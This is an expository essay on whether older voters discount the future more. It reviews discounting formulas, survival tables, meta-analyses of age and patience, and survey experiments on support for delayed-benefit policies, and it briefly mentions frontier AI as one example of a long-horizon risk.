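# Age, Time Preference and the Politics of Long-Horizon Technology Risk

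## The argument that ageing electorates neglect distant risks

Short-termism is the tendency of democratic politics to favour near benefits over larger distant ones. Political scientists usually trace it to elections, because a government that faces voters every few years gains little by spending money now to prevent harm that would occur under a later government. A popular addition to this account is that old people have less reason to care what happens in thirty years because they have fewer years ahead of them, so politics should become more short-sighted as most rich democracies age. People usually apply this argument to climate change and pensions. If it is sound, it should also apply to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), where the gravest harms people fear would come from systems that nobody has built yet.

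The proposed cure is often a future-generations body, meaning a public office or council that brings the interests of people not yet born into government decisions. Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, describe five countries' attempts for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and they open with the age argument. More than 40% of Germany's eligible voters are over 60, and in their view this imbalance contributes to crumbling infrastructure, unsustainable pensions, thin spending on education and an unfair split of the burdens of climate protection. The philosopher Tyler John, in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, sets out the reasoning almost step by step before rejecting it. In premises, it runs:

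1. Older people discount the future more than younger people do.
2. People judge public policy by that same discounting.
3. Elected politicians follow the voters.
4. Electorates are ageing.

Therefore elected governments neglect distant risks, and will neglect them more over time, unless a body insulated from elections represents future interests.

The argument moves from private impatience to public policy, a step readers can easily miss. Policy discounting means preferring a policy whose benefits to society arrive sooner over an otherwise equal one whose benefits arrive later. A person could be bad at saving for retirement and still vote for a sea wall. John points to a known gap between what people buy and what they vote for, in which citizens vote to raise their own taxes to fund green energy but don't buy it for their homes.

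The conclusion could also be true for reasons that have nothing to do with age. *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (Rose, 2024) summarises the usual explanations: voters prefer the short term, politicians need visible results before the next election, interest groups lobby for quick returns, and the unborn have no voice. The last three would persist even if every voter were thirty. The failure of the age argument would therefore not defeat the case for a future-generations body, but it would remove one reason to expect the problem to get worse.

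### What makes a risk long-horizon

Reducing a long-horizon risk requires sacrifices now for a benefit that comes later, may never come, and goes partly to other people. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) lists environmental protection, investment in people's skills and health, and public debt as the typical cases that democracies neglect. Disaster preparation is another example. Studies that John cites estimate that money spent on preparation brings 6 to 15 times the benefit of the same sum spent on relief afterwards, yet governments still spend heavily on relief.

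A person's discount rate can determine whether acting early looks sensible. The US Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2014, in a figure John quotes, that the net cost of mitigating climate change rises by about 40% for each decade of delay, or 3.4% a year. Somebody who discounts at 1% a year should therefore want to start immediately, while somebody who discounts at 5% would, on cost alone, prefer to wait.

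### Time preference and the discount rate

Time preference is how much less a person values a benefit because it comes later, with its size and certainty held fixed. The discount rate expresses this as a yearly percentage. In the standard exponential formula,

V = A/(1+r)^t

The value today of an amount A that arrives in t years is V = A/(1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate. A benefit of 100 due in 30 years is worth 100/2.43, or about 41, today at a rate of 3%, and 100/1.35, or about 74, at 1%. Over thirty years, even a difference of two percentage points in the discount rate reduces the present value by more than two-fifths.

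The exponential formula assumes that a person marks down every year of delay at the same rate. Real choices often violate it, and Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, review three decades of such anomalies. A common alternative is the hyperbolic formula,

V = A/(1+kt)

where k sets how steeply value falls. Here the yearly rate shrinks as the delay grows. With k = 0.25, a benefit loses value at 25% a year over the first year but only about 3% a year by the thirtieth.

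This matters for policy because a hyperbolic discounter, unlike an exponential one, can reverse a preference as a date approaches. If such a person (again with k = 0.25) is offered either 50 now or 100 in five years, the later sum is worth 44 today, so the person takes the 50. If both offers are delayed by ten years, they are worth 14 and 21 today, so the person prefers to wait for the 100. A voter like this might back a painful reform scheduled for the next decade and then oppose it when the decade arrives.

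Extrapolating casually from short delays to long ones is also unsafe, because the result depends heavily on the discounting formula. A person who discounts at 25% over one year would value 100 received in thirty years at about 12 under the hyperbolic formula and about 0.12 under the exponential one.

### What pure self-interest predicts

Neither formula includes death, which gives the age argument its intuitive force. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) applies the death rates of 2024 to an imaginary 100,000 newborns. Of these, 98,027 reach the age of 30 and 88,595 reach 60, so a 30-year-old has about a 90% chance of living another thirty years. A 65-year-old has a 12% chance, since 84,133 reach 65 and 10,093 reach 95.

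A benefit of 100 in thirty years is worth 90 to a 30-year-old and 12 to a 65-year-old, assuming neither is impatient and both care about it only if they are alive to enjoy it. If both also discount the future at 3% a year, the values fall to 37 and 5.

| Years until the benefit arrives | Age 30, survival only | Age 65, survival only | Age 30, survival and 3% discounting | Age 65, survival and 3% discounting |
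|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 | 83 | 73 | 62 |
| 20 | 96 | 52 | 53 | 29 |
| 30 | 90 | 12 | 37 | 5 |

Over thirty years, mortality works like an extra discount rate of 0.3% a year for the younger person and 7.3% a year for the older one. If people are selfish and can roughly estimate how long they will live, their discount rates should differ by seven percentage points, a gap large enough to be easy to detect in the evidence.

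Neither medical progress nor the difference between the sexes comes close to closing the gap. The table uses the death rates of a single year, so if medicine keeps improving, more of today's 65-year-olds will reach 95 than it implies. It also combines the sexes, though about 15% of women aged 65 would live another thirty years, compared with fewer than 9% of men.

The size of the gap between young and old depends heavily on the horizon, though. Americans in their late sixties die at a rate of about 1.5% a year, so over a delay of a few months survival should make almost no difference to anyone's choices. This is a problem for the research because many studies of age and discounting use delays of less than a year, as John complains. At very long horizons the gap closes again. A 30-year-old has about a 2% chance of being alive in seventy years, and so has hardly more selfish reason than a pensioner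 to care about what happens then. Self-interest might lead the young to protect the 2050s better than the old would, but it gives neither group a reason to protect people born in 2150.

It is also odd to blame pensioners for politicians' short horizons. The average American aged 65 can expect to live another 19.7 years, or nearly five presidential terms, so even a completely selfish retiree ought to care about problems well beyond the next election.

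### Impatience and its look-alikes

People may turn down a distant benefit for reasons other than impatience, and Frederick and colleagues stress the importance of distinguishing time preference from these other reasons. Doubt that the benefit will arrive is the easiest to confuse with it. Suppose one voter discounts at 3% a year and is certain that a promised benefit of 100 will arrive in thirty years. Another discounts at only 1% a year but gives the promise a 56% chance of being kept. Both value it at about 41, so researchers who see only their survey answers cannot tell them apart. A government might win over the doubter by making the promise more credible, but this would not sway the impatient voter, who already believes it.

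Self-interest can also make people appear short-sighted even if they are not impatient. An essay in The Political Quarterly uses the word "gerontonomia" for a stagnating economy that increasingly serves the needs of the elderly at the expense of future performance. *Interrogating the Political Economy of Age*, Alexander-Shaw's reply to that essay, describes the supposed mechanism: retired people have few incentives to care about policies that raise future productivity. This claim is about who gets what at a given stage of life, so even a very patient retired person could see little personal gain in a better-trained workforce.

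Concern for descendants, by contrast, raises the value that older people place on distant benefits. If the 65-year-old who values the thirty-year benefit at 12 has a grandchild who would receive the same benefit, and counts the grandchild's gain at half the weight of their own, the value rises to about 60. A childless 30-year-old still values the benefit at 90, but that is now one and a half times the older person's figure, down from more than seven times. John notes that some economic theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve of discounting by age, in which the young discount heavily because they lack self-control, people grow more patient as they acquire self-control and children, and impatience returns near the end of life. If that were right, middle-aged people would be the most inclined to protect future generations.

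### Age, cohort and period

Suppose a survey in 2026 finds that people of 70 discount the future more than people of 30. This could be an age effect, which is a change in attitudes that comes from growing older. It could also be a cohort effect, which is a lasting difference between people born at different times. The 70-year-olds were born in 1956 and the 30-year-olds in 1996, so they grew up under different conditions. A single survey cannot separate the two effects, because everyone answers in the same year and a person's age therefore determines their year of birth. It also cannot reveal a period effect, which is a change that affects people of all ages at a given time, such as one caused by a financial crisis, because there is no other year to compare it with.

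Repeating the survey does not by itself separate the effects of age, birth year and period (the time of the survey). The 70-year-olds of 2006 and those of 2026 are the same age, but they differ in both birth year and period. If researchers instead follow the same people for twenty years, birth year stays fixed, but age and period change together. Researchers can separate the three effects only by adding an assumption from outside the data, such as that period effects have no long-run trend.

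The age argument works only if short-sightedness comes from age itself rather than from birth cohort. If today's pensioners are short-sighted because of when they grew up, that outlook will die with them, and the pensioners of 2060 will have the attitudes that thirty-year-olds have today. The electorate could then grow older and more far-sighted at the same time. Few studies try to separate the two effects. John credits one, an analysis of 305 Swiss referendums, with finding age differences that cohort effects do not explain.

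### How old electorates are

The ageing of electorates is the only premise of this argument that nobody seriously disputes. Germany has unusually good figures because officials take turnout by age from the electoral rolls in a sample of districts instead of asking people whether they voted. Die Bundeswahlleiterin's *Wahl zum 21. Deutschen Bundestag am 23. Februar 2025* (2025) lists about 25.8 million of 60.5 million eligible voters as roughly 60 or older. This is 42.6%, up from 38.8% in 2021. In 2013 the share was 34.4%, or 21.3 million of 61.9 million (Federal Returning Officer, 2014). The share under 30 fell from 15.8% in 2013 to 13.0% in 2025. In the state of Baden-Württemberg, people aged 60 and over made up 26.0% of eligible voters in 1976 and 41.7% in 2025, according to the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg.

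Commentators often add that older people are more likely to vote. This is true in the United States, and the Pew Research Center found that it remained so in the 2024 presidential election. In Germany's 2025 election, age differences in turnout had little effect on older people's share of the vote. Turnout was about 78% among people under 25 and 85.5% among those in their sixties, but fell to 79.3% among those aged 70 and over. As a result, people aged 60 and over cast 42.4% of the votes, slightly less than their share of the electorate.

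The available figures for the European Union as a whole cover residents, not voters. De La Feld (2026) uses Eurostat data to report that the median age was 44.9 years at the start of 2025, up 2.1 years in a decade, and that 22% of people were 65 or older. The literature review *Ageing and the economy* includes a forecast that this share will approach 30% by 2050.

These are large demographic changes, but their political effect depends on how much attitudes differ between generations. Suppose that support for some long-term policy is ten percentage points higher among Germans under 60 than among those over 60. The ageing of the electorate since 2013 would then have lowered overall support by 0.8 percentage points. That could tip a close vote, and John accepts that small shifts may sometimes be enough to change energy policy. But such a small effect is weak support for a theory of democratic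 decline, unless the gap in attitudes is close to what pure self-interest predicts.

*Ageing equally* argues that politicians mostly do not court older voters out of proportion to their numbers. Pensioners' parties and lobby groups sometimes push for policies that benefit older voters at everyone else's expense, especially in the United States and Britain, but governments generally choose their policies for other reasons. The book regards blaming older voters for the results as an attribution error.

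## Do older people discount the future more?

The age argument starts from private impatience, which researchers usually measure with money. Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026), in *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, asked American adults to choose between options such as $1,250 now and $2,500 in a year. A person with no preference between the two has a discount rate of 100% a year, since 2,500/(1 + 1.00) = 1,250. Someone who would rather wait has a lower rate, and is next offered $1,875 now or $2,500 in a year. Taking the $1,875 puts the rate above 33%. The next offer is then $1,563 now, and taking that puts the rate above 60%. After six choices, the researchers know to within about $20 what the delayed $2,500 is worth to that person today.

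The resulting discount rates are too high to take literally. Huffman, Maurer and Mitchell (2017), in *Time discounting and economic decision-making in the older population*, found an average of 54% a year among Americans aged 70 and over. Even the 28% to 30% they quote from samples of all ages in the United States, Denmark and Germany is far above market interest rates. This may be partly because people who need cash look impatient. In *Do behavioral drivers matter for healthcare decision-making during crises?*, a survey of low-income women in El Salvador, 78% preferred $10 today to $21.50 in a year, which implies a rate above 115%. The rates are more useful for comparing people who live in similar circumstances.

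### Three decades of results

The earliest study of age differences among adults contradicted the popular view. Leonard Green and colleagues reported in 1994 that older adults discounted delayed money less than college students did, and college students less than sixth-graders. In *Aging and Economic Preferences*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2023) put the correlation between age and discounting in that study at −0.72, a very large effect for psychology. The negative sign means that older people were more patient. The second study, in 2002, found a correlation of 0.30 in the opposite direction, and the two studies combined showed no significant relationship. Bagaïni and colleagues concluded from a statistical test that chance probably could not explain how far the 1994 result lay from everything published since.

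In *Temporal discounting across adulthood* (2022), Seaman, Abiodun and colleagues pooled 37 studies in which 104,737 participants chose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. The correlation between age and discounting was −0.068, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.170 to 0.035. It did not detectably depend on whether the money was real or hypothetical, or whether the delays lasted days or years. Bagaïni and colleagues later added newer studies, dropped unpublished ones, and found a correlation of −0.04 (−0.07 to −0.01) among 115,496 people. This is statistically distinguishable from zero, but well short of the 0.1 they had chosen as the smallest effect worth caring about.

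If a correlation of −0.068 described two equally large groups, one young and one old, a randomly chosen older person would be more patient than a randomly chosen younger person about 54 times in 100. The upper end of the interval, 0.035, is the most support these studies can give to the claim that older people are less patient, and at that value the younger person would be more patient about 52 times in 100.

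These results do not rule out an effect of mortality. Over one year, the risk of dying should add only about 1.5 percentage points to the discount rate of an American in their late sixties, whereas the standard deviation of individual discount rates was 35 points in the over-70s sample of Huffman and colleagues. A gap of 1.5 points would produce a correlation of about 0.02, which is inside the interval that Seaman and colleagues report.

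### Longer delays and future losses

Wan and colleagues found that older participants looked slightly more patient, with a correlation of 0.13 between age and patience among 596 people aged 20 to 80. The delays ran up to ten years, long enough that older people's lower odds of living to collect a reward should alone have made them look less patient. Nine-tenths of the period covered by the researchers' summary measure lies more than a year away, so the measure mostly reflects long delays, and quick payoffs cannot be driving the result. The result still calls for caution because the researchers had to discard 257 of 861 recruits for failing simple attention checks.

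Lu and Loeckenhoff (2024), in *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting*, also found that older people were more patient. They studied 461 Americans aged 18 to 96, again using delays of up to ten years. Older participants also felt more closely connected to their future selves, but this did not explain why they discounted less.

Choices about receiving money later can make older people look more patient than they are about their own future, because a 75-year-old who chooses $30,000 in ten years may be thinking of a daughter who would inherit it. With a bill, a selfish person might choose to delay payment in the hope of dying first. Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2025), in *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed monetary losses*, gave 594 adults choices about payments they would have to make, from $150 to $30,000, at delays of one month to ten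 years. Older people discounted these future losses less, so they were more willing to pay now to avoid a larger bill later. Discounting fell between the ages of 35 and 65 and then stayed roughly level until 80, and the differences between ages were larger when more money was at stake.

Of all the laboratory tasks, this one most resembles paying to prevent a distant disaster, and the older participants did better at it. The resemblance is limited because the losses were hypothetical and personal, and the horizon was ten years, whereas self-interest should divide young and old most sharply over thirty.

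### The case for impatience in old age

The best evidence that older people discount the future more comes from people over 70, whom many studies barely cover. Huffman and colleagues asked 591 of them in the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, a series of questions that started with a choice between $100 today and $154 in a year. The discount rate rose by about five percentage points for each decade of age. This estimate is imprecise, and in two of the three statistical models it was significant only at the 10% level. But the average rate of 54% was nearly double what other researchers had found with similar questions in samples of all ages.

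Mortality could account for roughly half of the rise. American death rates from 2024 imply a yearly risk of dying of about 2% between ages 65 and 75 and 5% between 75 and 85. But other results in the same study fit this explanation badly. People who expected to live unusually long were no more patient than the rest, and people with serious illnesses discounted less, perhaps because patient people look after themselves and are more likely to survive a stroke or cancer. Those with a diagnosed cognitive deficit had discount rates 21 points higher, but the age trend remained after the researchers controlled for this.

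Young and old people may both be less patient than middle-aged people, in which case a simple correlation with age could be near zero and hide the pattern. Richter and Mata, in *Age differences in intertemporal choice*, found this pattern in a random sample of German households. They paid some of their 1,491 participants real money based on their choices. Middle-aged people were the most patient when the delay was twelve months, but the pattern disappeared when the delay was one month. Seaman and colleagues found little support for this pattern in the 12 datasets for which they had individual answers, and Wan and colleagues found none among people aged 35 to 80.

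If Richter and Mata are right that middle-aged people are the most patient, ageing could still make an electorate less patient by reducing their share of voters. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of eligible German voters aged 30 to 59 fell from about 50% to 44%. But this would be a weak reason to single out pensioners, as critics usually do, because it implies that young people are also less patient than the middle-aged.

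All 37 studies in the 2022 meta-analysis compared people of different ages at one time, so they cannot separate the effects of age from those of birth cohort. Huffman and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that cohorts explain their own result, since their participants were born within a fairly narrow span of years. They also cite a survey by Falk and colleagues that found some evidence that patience declines with age in many countries, even though older people in those countries lived through very different histories. They accept that this evidence is not definitive.

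### Why theory points both ways

Bagaïni and colleagues list seven accounts of how ageing should affect time preference. Four predict more patience, one predicts less, one predicts that discounting follows a U-shaped curve, and one allows either direction, depending on the task. Some of the reasons for greater patience have little to do with wisdom. For example, time seems to pass faster as people age, so a year's wait may feel shorter.

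Socioemotional selectivity theory predicts that older people will be less patient because, it holds, people who sense their time running out care more about what is meaningful now and less about preparing for later. Its supporters can fairly object that money is the wrong thing to test it with. Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen (2023), in *Older Age Is Associated with Temporal Discounting of Time Use*, gave boring tasks to 120 people aged 22 to 96 in a laboratory. Participants could swap five minutes of these tasks for something emotionally meaningful that day, or swap a larger amount of time at their next visit, six months later. Older people were less willing to wait for the meaningful time, but no less willing to wait for money. Seaman, Gorlick and colleagues (2016), in *Adult age differences in decision making across domains*, gave 92 adults hypothetical choices and reported that discounting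 of social and health rewards increases with age.

These studies are small, but they suggest that older people may be impatient specifically for things they must be alive and well to enjoy. The political effect depends on the policy. Such impatience might lead a retired voter to prefer shorter hospital queues this year to medical research that won't help patients until 2050. It is much less relevant to how they would view a flood barrier that will protect the house their children inherit.

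Among participants over 35, Wan and colleagues found that higher income predicted patience better than age did, with a correlation of 0.27 against 0.17. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, which gathered 13,629 responses from 61 countries, people in poorer countries typically discounted future gains more. But Wan's older participants were slightly poorer than the middle-aged ones, so income cannot explain why they were more patient. Wan and colleagues suggest instead that emotional stability grows with age and protects older people from the stress of having little money. They found an age difference only in households with incomes below $80,000, which fits this explanation. The support is weak, though, because the difference between income groups was not itself statistically significant and participants' distress did not predict their discounting.

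Self-control may matter mostly at the start of adult life. *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting* cites robust evidence that self-control improves during adolescence, and a meta-analysis that found little sign of a general decline in old age. Much of the improvement has therefore happened by the time people can vote.

The wish to leave a legacy seems to matter more. In the over-70s sample, people who expected to leave a bequest had discount rates 11 to 12 points lower than those who did not, a difference as large as that associated with more than two decades of ageing. Having living children made no significant difference. Huffman and colleagues interpret the bequest result as the effect of a time horizon that extends beyond death. Causation could also run the other way, because patient people save more and so have something to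 leave. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for income in one of their models, but income is a poor guide to retired people's wealth.

Older people differ in how much they discount the future. In *Temporal discounting in later life*, Kulati, Myck and Pasini (2023) offered Poles aged 50 and over 40 choices between money today and more money within three months. Of the 1,405 who answered every question, 37% always chose the later payment and 7% never did. Those with higher incomes and better arithmetic skills tended to be more patient.

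### Concern for people not yet born

People's impatience about their own money is a poor guide to how much they think future people matter. At a discount rate of 54% a year, a sum due in thirty years is worth about 1/420,000 of that amount today. Applied to lives, that rate would make one death today worse than 400,000 deaths in thirty years, which hardly anyone believes. Someone can choose $100 now over a larger sum later and still believe that a child born in 2150 matters as much as a child born now.

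There is much less direct evidence on how this moral concern varies with age than there is on money. The nearest substitute is evidence on generosity towards strangers. In the dictator game, a player receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous recipient. Bagaïni and colleagues pooled 28 results from this and similar tasks, covering 2,997 people, and found that older people gave slightly more (a correlation of 0.11, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21). An earlier meta-analysis that also included self-reports found a correlation of 0.24. Both figures may be too high, since Bagaïni and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured positive results. Older people may also give more because they have more to spare.

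More importantly, the strangers in these games are alive. People who are generous to living strangers may not be generous to the unborn. The wish to leave a legacy may not extend to future generations in general either, since legacies usually benefit particular heirs. A retired couple might save patiently for their grandchildren but vote against taxes that would help other people's grandchildren. The evidence gives no reason to think that older people care less about future generations, but it is far too weak to show that they care more.

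The first premise of the age argument, that older people discount the future more, is false as a general claim about adults and money. It may be true of people well past 70, and of benefits that nobody can enjoy after death, but these exceptions are too narrow to support a theory about every voter over 60. The age argument would need evidence that older people reject public policies because the benefits come late, regardless of how they discount their own money.

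## How voters weigh policies that pay off late

Real policies with delayed benefits are often also expensive, complicated or partisan, so ordinary opinion polls cannot show whether people object to the delay itself. Experimenters isolate the effect of delay by inventing a policy and changing only when its benefits arrive. Jacobs and Matthews (2008), in *Does Timing Matter?*, did this with Social Security, the American public pension. They told 1,067 adults that the programme would eventually run short of money, and that a modest tax rise and benefit cut now would prevent much larger ones later. The shortage was five, ten or forty years away, depending on the version people read.

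Support for the reform, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10 higher when the shortage was five years away than when it was forty years away. Jacobs and Matthews consider this a moderate effect, about as large as the difference in support between people with and without a college degree. They later added a second wave of interviews and again found significant discounting (*Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, 2012). A real 35-year difference might matter more, because many participants did not believe the longest delay. When asked afterwards, first-wave participants who had read "40 years" gave a median estimate of 20 years, while those who had read "5 years" gave a median of 6.

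Participants probably were not discounting in the economist's sense. The promised saving was the same size at every date, so the reform was like an investment that returned about 15% a year over five years but only 2% over forty, and even a patient person might prefer the five-year version. Jacobs and Matthews therefore gave some participants versions in which the saving grew with the delay, keeping the return at 2.9% a year. This made no detectable difference. People reacted to the date but did not require a larger saving for a longer wait, as they would if they were applying a discount rate.

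In February 2019, Christensen and Rapeli asked 830 adults in Finland to make seven choices, each between two policies that differed in timing, cost, likelihood of success and four other features. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features vary at random so that researchers can measure the effect of each. People were as willing to choose a policy that would pay off in five to ten years as one that would pay off within two. A delay of 20 to 30 years made them 3.7 percentage points less likely to choose a policy, while a large tax increase made them 19 points less likely to do so.

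Christensen and Rapeli had expected younger people to mind a long delay less, but found no sign of this. The penalty for delay was statistically significant only among people aged 46 to 60. With just 156 participants over 60, they could have missed a modest effect in the oldest group. Still, their result is the opposite of the U-shaped pattern that some researchers find with money, in which the middle-aged are the most patient.

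In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, Barnfield (2024) notes that Jacobs and Matthews also found that age did not change the effect of delay. He bases his own experiment on that of Sparkman, Lee and Macdonald (2021), in which Japanese participants' support for a policy fell roughly linearly as the delay grew to fifty years.

### Benefits that arrive after death

Finding no difference between age groups does not quite rule out self-interest. A 30-year-old and a 70-year-old might both insist on living to see a policy's benefits, and differ only in how long they could wait. Barnfield looked for a sudden drop in support at the point when people expected to be dead.

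On 17 April 2023 he surveyed 2,405 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online panel that pays its participants. Of these, 802 were aged 20 to 34, 803 were 35 to 54, and 800 were 55 or over. Each person made eight choices, each between two policies that would save British lives. The policies varied in cost (£10 million to £500 million), area (security, natural disaster prevention, environmental protection or healthcare), the number of lives saved (500 to 100,000) and the delay before they paid off. Some participants saw the delay as a number of years, up to 100. The others read that the benefits would arrive within their lifetime, shortly after it or long after it.

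Among the over-55s who saw a number of years, the chance of choosing a policy was 19 percentage points lower if it paid off in 50 years than if it paid off in 10. At 100 years it was 32 points lower. Self-interest could explain a steep fall between 10 and 30 years, when many of them would die, but not a fall between 65 and 100 years, when practically all of them would be dead either way. The actual decline was much smoother:

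| Change in delay, over-55s | Fall in the chance of choosing the policy | Fall per extra year of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 years | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| 30 to 50 years | 9 points | 0.45 points |
| 50 to 65 years | about 5 points | about 0.3 points |
| 65 to 100 years | 8 points | 0.2 points |

About 13 of the 32 points come after the 50-year mark, when even the youngest member of this group would be 105. The young showed no break either. People aged 20 to 34 should have reacted most strongly to the step from 50 to 65 years, but a policy lost only 4 points with them at that step, and 12 at the step from 65 to 100 years. At that last step, it lost 10 points among people aged 35 to 54 and 8 among the over-55s, so the oldest participants were no harsher than the rest on benefits a century away.

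Mentioning death outright made little difference. A policy lost 8 points when its benefits moved from within a participant's lifetime to shortly after it, and another 6 when they moved to long after it. In July 2023, Barnfield recontacted 1,995 of the participants and asked how long they expected to live. Support did not drop abruptly when benefits came after a participant's expected death. Parents penalised delay as much as people without children did, people on the left as much as people on the right, and people with high concern for strangers' welfare as much as people with low concern.

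The number of lives saved mattered more to participants than the timing. They much preferred policies that would save 100,000 lives in the distant future to policies that would save 500 within their lifetimes. If the near policy pays off in ten years and the distant one in a hundred, anyone with this preference must discount lives at less than about 6% a year. That is far below the rates found in studies of personal money, so people do not apply their private discount rates to politics, although the age argument assumes they do. But the distant policy saves 200 times as many lives, which makes this an easy test, and even someone who discounted lives at an ordinary 3% a year would prefer it.

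Barnfield acknowledges that the policies in his study were hypothetical and abstract, and that people might think more about their own lifespans if a politician opposing a real policy drew attention to them. His results also come from one country and one online panel, whose members were matched to the wider electorate on sex and ethnicity but may differ from it in other ways.

The choice of benefit is a more serious limitation. Even a policy that saves 100,000 lives would save fewer than one Briton in 600, so participants had almost no personal stake in any of these policies, whenever they paid off. The experiment is good evidence that people do not judge benefits to society by whether they will live to see them. It is much weaker evidence about policies that benefit voters financially, such as pensions, where Barnfield thinks the lifespan might matter more.

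### Impatience or doubt

Voters who seem impatient may instead doubt that a benefit will arrive, and this doubt tends to grow with the delay. A long-term policy can fail because the forecasts behind it were wrong, or because a later government cancels it or spends the money on something else. Suppose a policy has a 2% chance of failing each year. A benefit due in five years then has about a 90% chance of arriving, while the same benefit due in forty years has about a 45% chance. A perfectly patient voter who believed this would value the later benefit half as much as the earlier one.

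Jacobs and Matthews think this kind of doubt explains most policy discounting. In their first survey, the timing of the benefits made no detectable difference to people who trusted the government not to waste tax money. Among people who lacked that trust and had read nothing about the reform's chances of success, delaying the benefits from five years to forty lowered willingness to pay by 18 points on a 100-point scale.

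That contrast is less solid than it looks. Jacobs and Matthews tried three questions about trust, and the contrast appeared only with the one about waste. Even with that question, it was statistically significant for willingness to pay but not for general support. Trust also cannot be assigned at random, so people who distrust the government may differ in other ways that affect how they react to delay.

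Jacobs and Matthews told some participants, chosen at random, that experts agreed the plan would work and that it was a simple matter of bookkeeping. In the first wave of the survey, this reassurance barely changed people's confidence and did not detectably weaken the effect of delay. But in a later account for general readers, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), they report that the same reassurance shrank the effect significantly.

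The Finnish experiment supports this explanation only in part. Participants preferred policies that were more likely to succeed, and the penalty for delay may have been small because each policy came with a stated likelihood of success, so participants had less to guess. But Christensen and Rapeli found no significant link between political trust and the effect of delay. Only 87 of their participants had high trust, too few for a precise estimate.

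Another way to separate the two explanations is to measure each person's patience apart from their attitude to risk, which the usual questions about money now or later cannot do, and see whether patience predicts their political views. Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring time preferences in large surveys*, used a method called convex time budgets, which lets people split a sum between an earlier and a later date. It assumes that a person tries to get the most out of

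U = x^α + βδ^k y^α

where x is the money received today and y the money received k days later. Patience is δ, β captures any special pull of immediate money, and α shows how strongly the person prefers to spread the money over both dates, which Bechtel and colleagues treat as risk aversion. Each participant makes 24 choices. Changing the reward for waiting while the delay stays the same reveals α, and changing the delay reveals δ.

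Bechtel and colleagues first tried the measure on a local problem. They asked Americans whether they would rather pay for repairs to their region's water pipes with equal payments over five years or with payments that were low at first and high later. People with above-average patience were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to choose equal payments, as expected if they give future bills more weight. But patience did not predict support for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, removing carbon from the air, reducing public debt or investing in people's skills.

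A simpler measure, which asked people how willing they were to give something up now for a later benefit, did predict support for such policies. It also predicted support for paid maternity leave, which has little to do with patience. Bechtel and colleagues suspect that some people describe themselves flatteringly and endorse whatever policy sounds good. The same problem could affect any survey in which people who call themselves far-sighted favour far-sighted policies.

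The more elaborate measure also has problems. About 16% of participants never split the money, so the researchers could not estimate their patience, and in a follow-up only 40% correctly answered all four questions about how the task worked. Such confusion could hide a weak link between patience and views on climate policy. The results make it harder to blame opposition to such policies on impatience, but they do not show that doubt is the cause.

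Other studies differ on how much patience matters. *Discounting or Ideology?* reports an experiment by Bolsen, Reifler and Shapiro in which 801 Americans read that the country had to act on climate change immediately, within one year or within ten years. On average, the deadline made no difference. People who discounted money heavily were less supportive of action, but political ideology mattered three to ten times as much. *Valuing the Future* (Gazmararian 2024) cites newer work by Bechtel and Mannino in which more patient people favoured larger investments in disaster preparedness.

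Gazmararian studied whether becoming a parent might make people care more about the future. He used a survey of the same 9,500 Americans in 2010, 2012 and 2014, during which time 187 became parents. Support for immediate action on climate change rose by 4.3 percentage points among the new parents, compared with similar people who had no children. He attributes this partly to longer time horizons, by which he means a sense of responsibility for future generations as well as a lower discount rate. On that definition, having a child could make people care more about the climate without making them more patient, which may explain why Barnfield found parents no more tolerant of delay than anyone else.

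The two explanations imply different policies. If voters are impatient, a government needs to change when the costs and benefits arrive, for example by phasing in the costs or choosing climate measures that also clean the air this year. If voters doubt that the benefits will arrive, legal guarantees may help. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment when the law reserved the money for that purpose in a trust fund. They were also much more willing to pay fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project.

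If voters are simply impatient, a future-generations body would have to overrule them or change their minds. But if they doubt that later governments will keep long-term commitments, the body could give them what they already want by making those commitments harder to abandon. Voters would have to trust the body more than they trust politicians, though, or they would doubt it too.

### Whether politicians follow voters

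Even if voters are fairly patient, politicians may not know it. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) asked more than 1,500 Canadian local politicians, over three years, about a crumbling bridge. One option was to patch it up within months, which would make it last another ten years. The other was to build a new bridge, which would take five years and last at least sixty, with heavy traffic during construction.

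In 2022 the researchers also asked politicians whether voters think about the short or the long term. Of those who answered, 48% leaned towards the short term, 35% towards the long term, and 17% chose the midpoint. Politicians who believed that voters think long-term were significantly more willing to build the new bridge. When the researchers described the traffic problems more vividly, support for the bridge fell, mostly among politicians who thought voters were short-sighted.

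The date of the next election made no detectable difference to politicians' choices. This does not fit well with the usual account of short-termism, in which politicians grow more short-sighted as the vote approaches. Politicians' beliefs about voters fit the results better, but they may not cause the choices, since a politician who already thinks long-term could easily assume that voters do too. King's College London, summarising research by Lucas, Sheffer and others, reports that these beliefs are strikingly similar across countries with very different political systems.

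Cronert and Nyman (2023), in *Do voters' biases impede future-oriented policy-making?*, surveyed 3,925 Swedish local councillors, focusing on those in governing coalitions, and found that most thought electoral competition encourages public investment. Spending records also show that Swedish municipalities invest more in years when they face close elections. Councillors were less willing to invest when the money had to come from tax rises or spending cuts instead of an existing surplus.

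These findings contradict the claim that elections always shorten politicians' horizons, but they may not apply far beyond parks and bridges. Voters can see a bridge going up, and the construction may give some of them jobs, so a politician can win credit long before the full benefits arrive. But when a drainage scheme prevents a flood, voters see nothing happen and may conclude that they never needed the scheme.

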